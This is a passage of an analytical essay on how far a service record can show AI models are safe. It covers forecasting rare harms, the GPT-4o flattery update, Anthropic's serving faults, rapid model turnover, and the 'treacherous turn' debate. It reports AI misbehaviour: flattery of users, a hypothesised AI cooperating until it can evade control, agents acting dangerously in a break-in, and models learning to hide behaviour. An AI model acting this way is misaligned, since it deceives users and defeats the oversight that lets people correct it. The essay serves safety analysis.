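A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer and might conclude that the model was safe. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one in every six times it is asked.

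Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model power. Its forecasts were useful for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. In one set of tests, about 86% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are less precise than a crash rate, but a developer who has seen no failures may have no better estimate.

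The forecast assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the sample. It does not account for attackers who adapt to the model, or for behaviour that depends on something absent from every sampled query, such as access to a new tool. It also covers only behaviours that somebody thought to measure.

### Two failures that evaluations missed

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was unusually flattering. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

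In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more flattering. The company thought the new reward had weakened the effect of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

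OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so their approval was poor evidence that the model was behaving well. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

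Anthropic's failure came from the equipment and software that ran its models. In August and early September 2025, three faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
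- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in program code.
- Also in late August, a change to how the software picked the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips. The software sometimes discarded the most likely word.

The faults overlapped and affected different models and types of hardware at different rates, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent and engineers took weeks to separate the causes. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

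Both companies learned about the problem largely from their users. That worked because users can see bad answers and excessive flattery. If a model quietly inserted a weakness into a program, users might not notice it or complain.

Anthropic's case also shows that a model's service record depends on the servers and software around it as well as on the model itself. The same Claude model gave worse answers when those changed. An assessor relying on a long record must therefore check whether the developer kept them stable too.

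### Why the record keeps restarting

Developers replace language models faster than most industries replace their products. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. So even a billion sessions with one model may be mostly evidence about a product that few people still use.

New models can also do more, and developers give them more tools. A model that only answers questions cannot delete a company's files. If its successor can, the earlier record contains no sessions in which the model could have deleted files by mistake. As users come to trust a model, they give it longer and more important jobs.

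All copies of a model share its faults. A thousand employees will make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake when they meet the same situation, such as a misleading web page. The average number of sessions per failure can hide this danger, because it does not show whether the failures happened together.

Part of the record from earlier models can still be useful. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that removes the final answer from stored conversations with earlier models and has a new model write a replacement. Reviewers or automated graders then check the new answers for misconduct. The conversations are a sample of real operating conditions, and they look less like a test than artificial examples do, but they cannot show what people will ask of a model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

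A developer can also argue that its *process* has a good record. Waymo, for example, says that good results in service build confidence in the methods it uses to approve new releases. For language models, the record of such a process is short. If a developer has released five successive models without a serious failure, the formula for past projects gives a probability of (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 86%, that the sixth will also succeed. This figure is the same whether those five models handled a million sessions or a billion, provided that a serious fault would have shown up, because the developer has used its process only five times.

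Better behaviour may not mean less risk. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic considered the model the best-aligned it had released by every available measure, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any of its predecessors, because a more capable model gets harder tasks and more freedom. Anthropic compared it to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them on harder climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but each incident does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times higher.

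### Does good conduct carry over to more powerful systems?

The most serious objection to relying on a record is that an AI might behave well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines driverless vehicles and other AI systems having fewer accidents as they become smarter, which leads people to conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then build a system whose aims conflict with theirs and that is smart enough to see that it should cooperate until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

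Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test and correct an AI only before it can resist, but their methods have to work afterwards, under conditions that no test has covered. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can examine on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. If the first failure in the new conditions leads to human extinction, nobody will be able to learn from it.

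In Bostrom's example, the AI behaves differently because it recognises that its situation has changed. This differs from the usual problem with putting a system to a new use. When engineers moved guidance software from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, the software did not detect that the rocket had changed.

Defenders of staged release doubt that AI will become powerful all at once. OpenAI said in 2025 that it no longer expected a single such moment, but a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. If so, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the present one and studying its failures. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures before it.

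The two sides disagree about how likely a badly aligned AI would be to give itself away early. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a system would turn against people if it became powerful enough. If such a system would certainly behave well while weak, a perfect record leaves the estimate at 20%, however long the record is. But if it would have had a 90% chance of doing something suspicious on the way, the estimate falls to

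(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

An AI whose abilities grew unevenly might well reveal that it was dangerous. It might want to evade control before it was good at hiding this, or it might misjudge whether anyone was watching. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this view some support, since the agents behaved dangerously while people could still detect and stop them. The break-in is weaker evidence about a system that plans to wait until people can't stop it, because such a system would not have taken part.

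How developers respond to early failures also matters. Finding and removing the cause of a failure should make the next system safer, but simply training the model until the behaviour disappears may teach it to hide the behaviour, in which case the clean record that follows is misleading.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary service data cannot settle the question, because the AI could not have successfully resisted people in any of those sessions. Some earlier evidence is still useful, however. A weak system that schemes clumsily would be a warning, and researchers who could read a model's aims from its internal workings would not have to rely on its conduct alone. Staged release is most useful when each increase in ability is small and developers wait long enough for failures to appear. If they release a new model every three months, they may have little time to find the cause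 of one failure before the next release.
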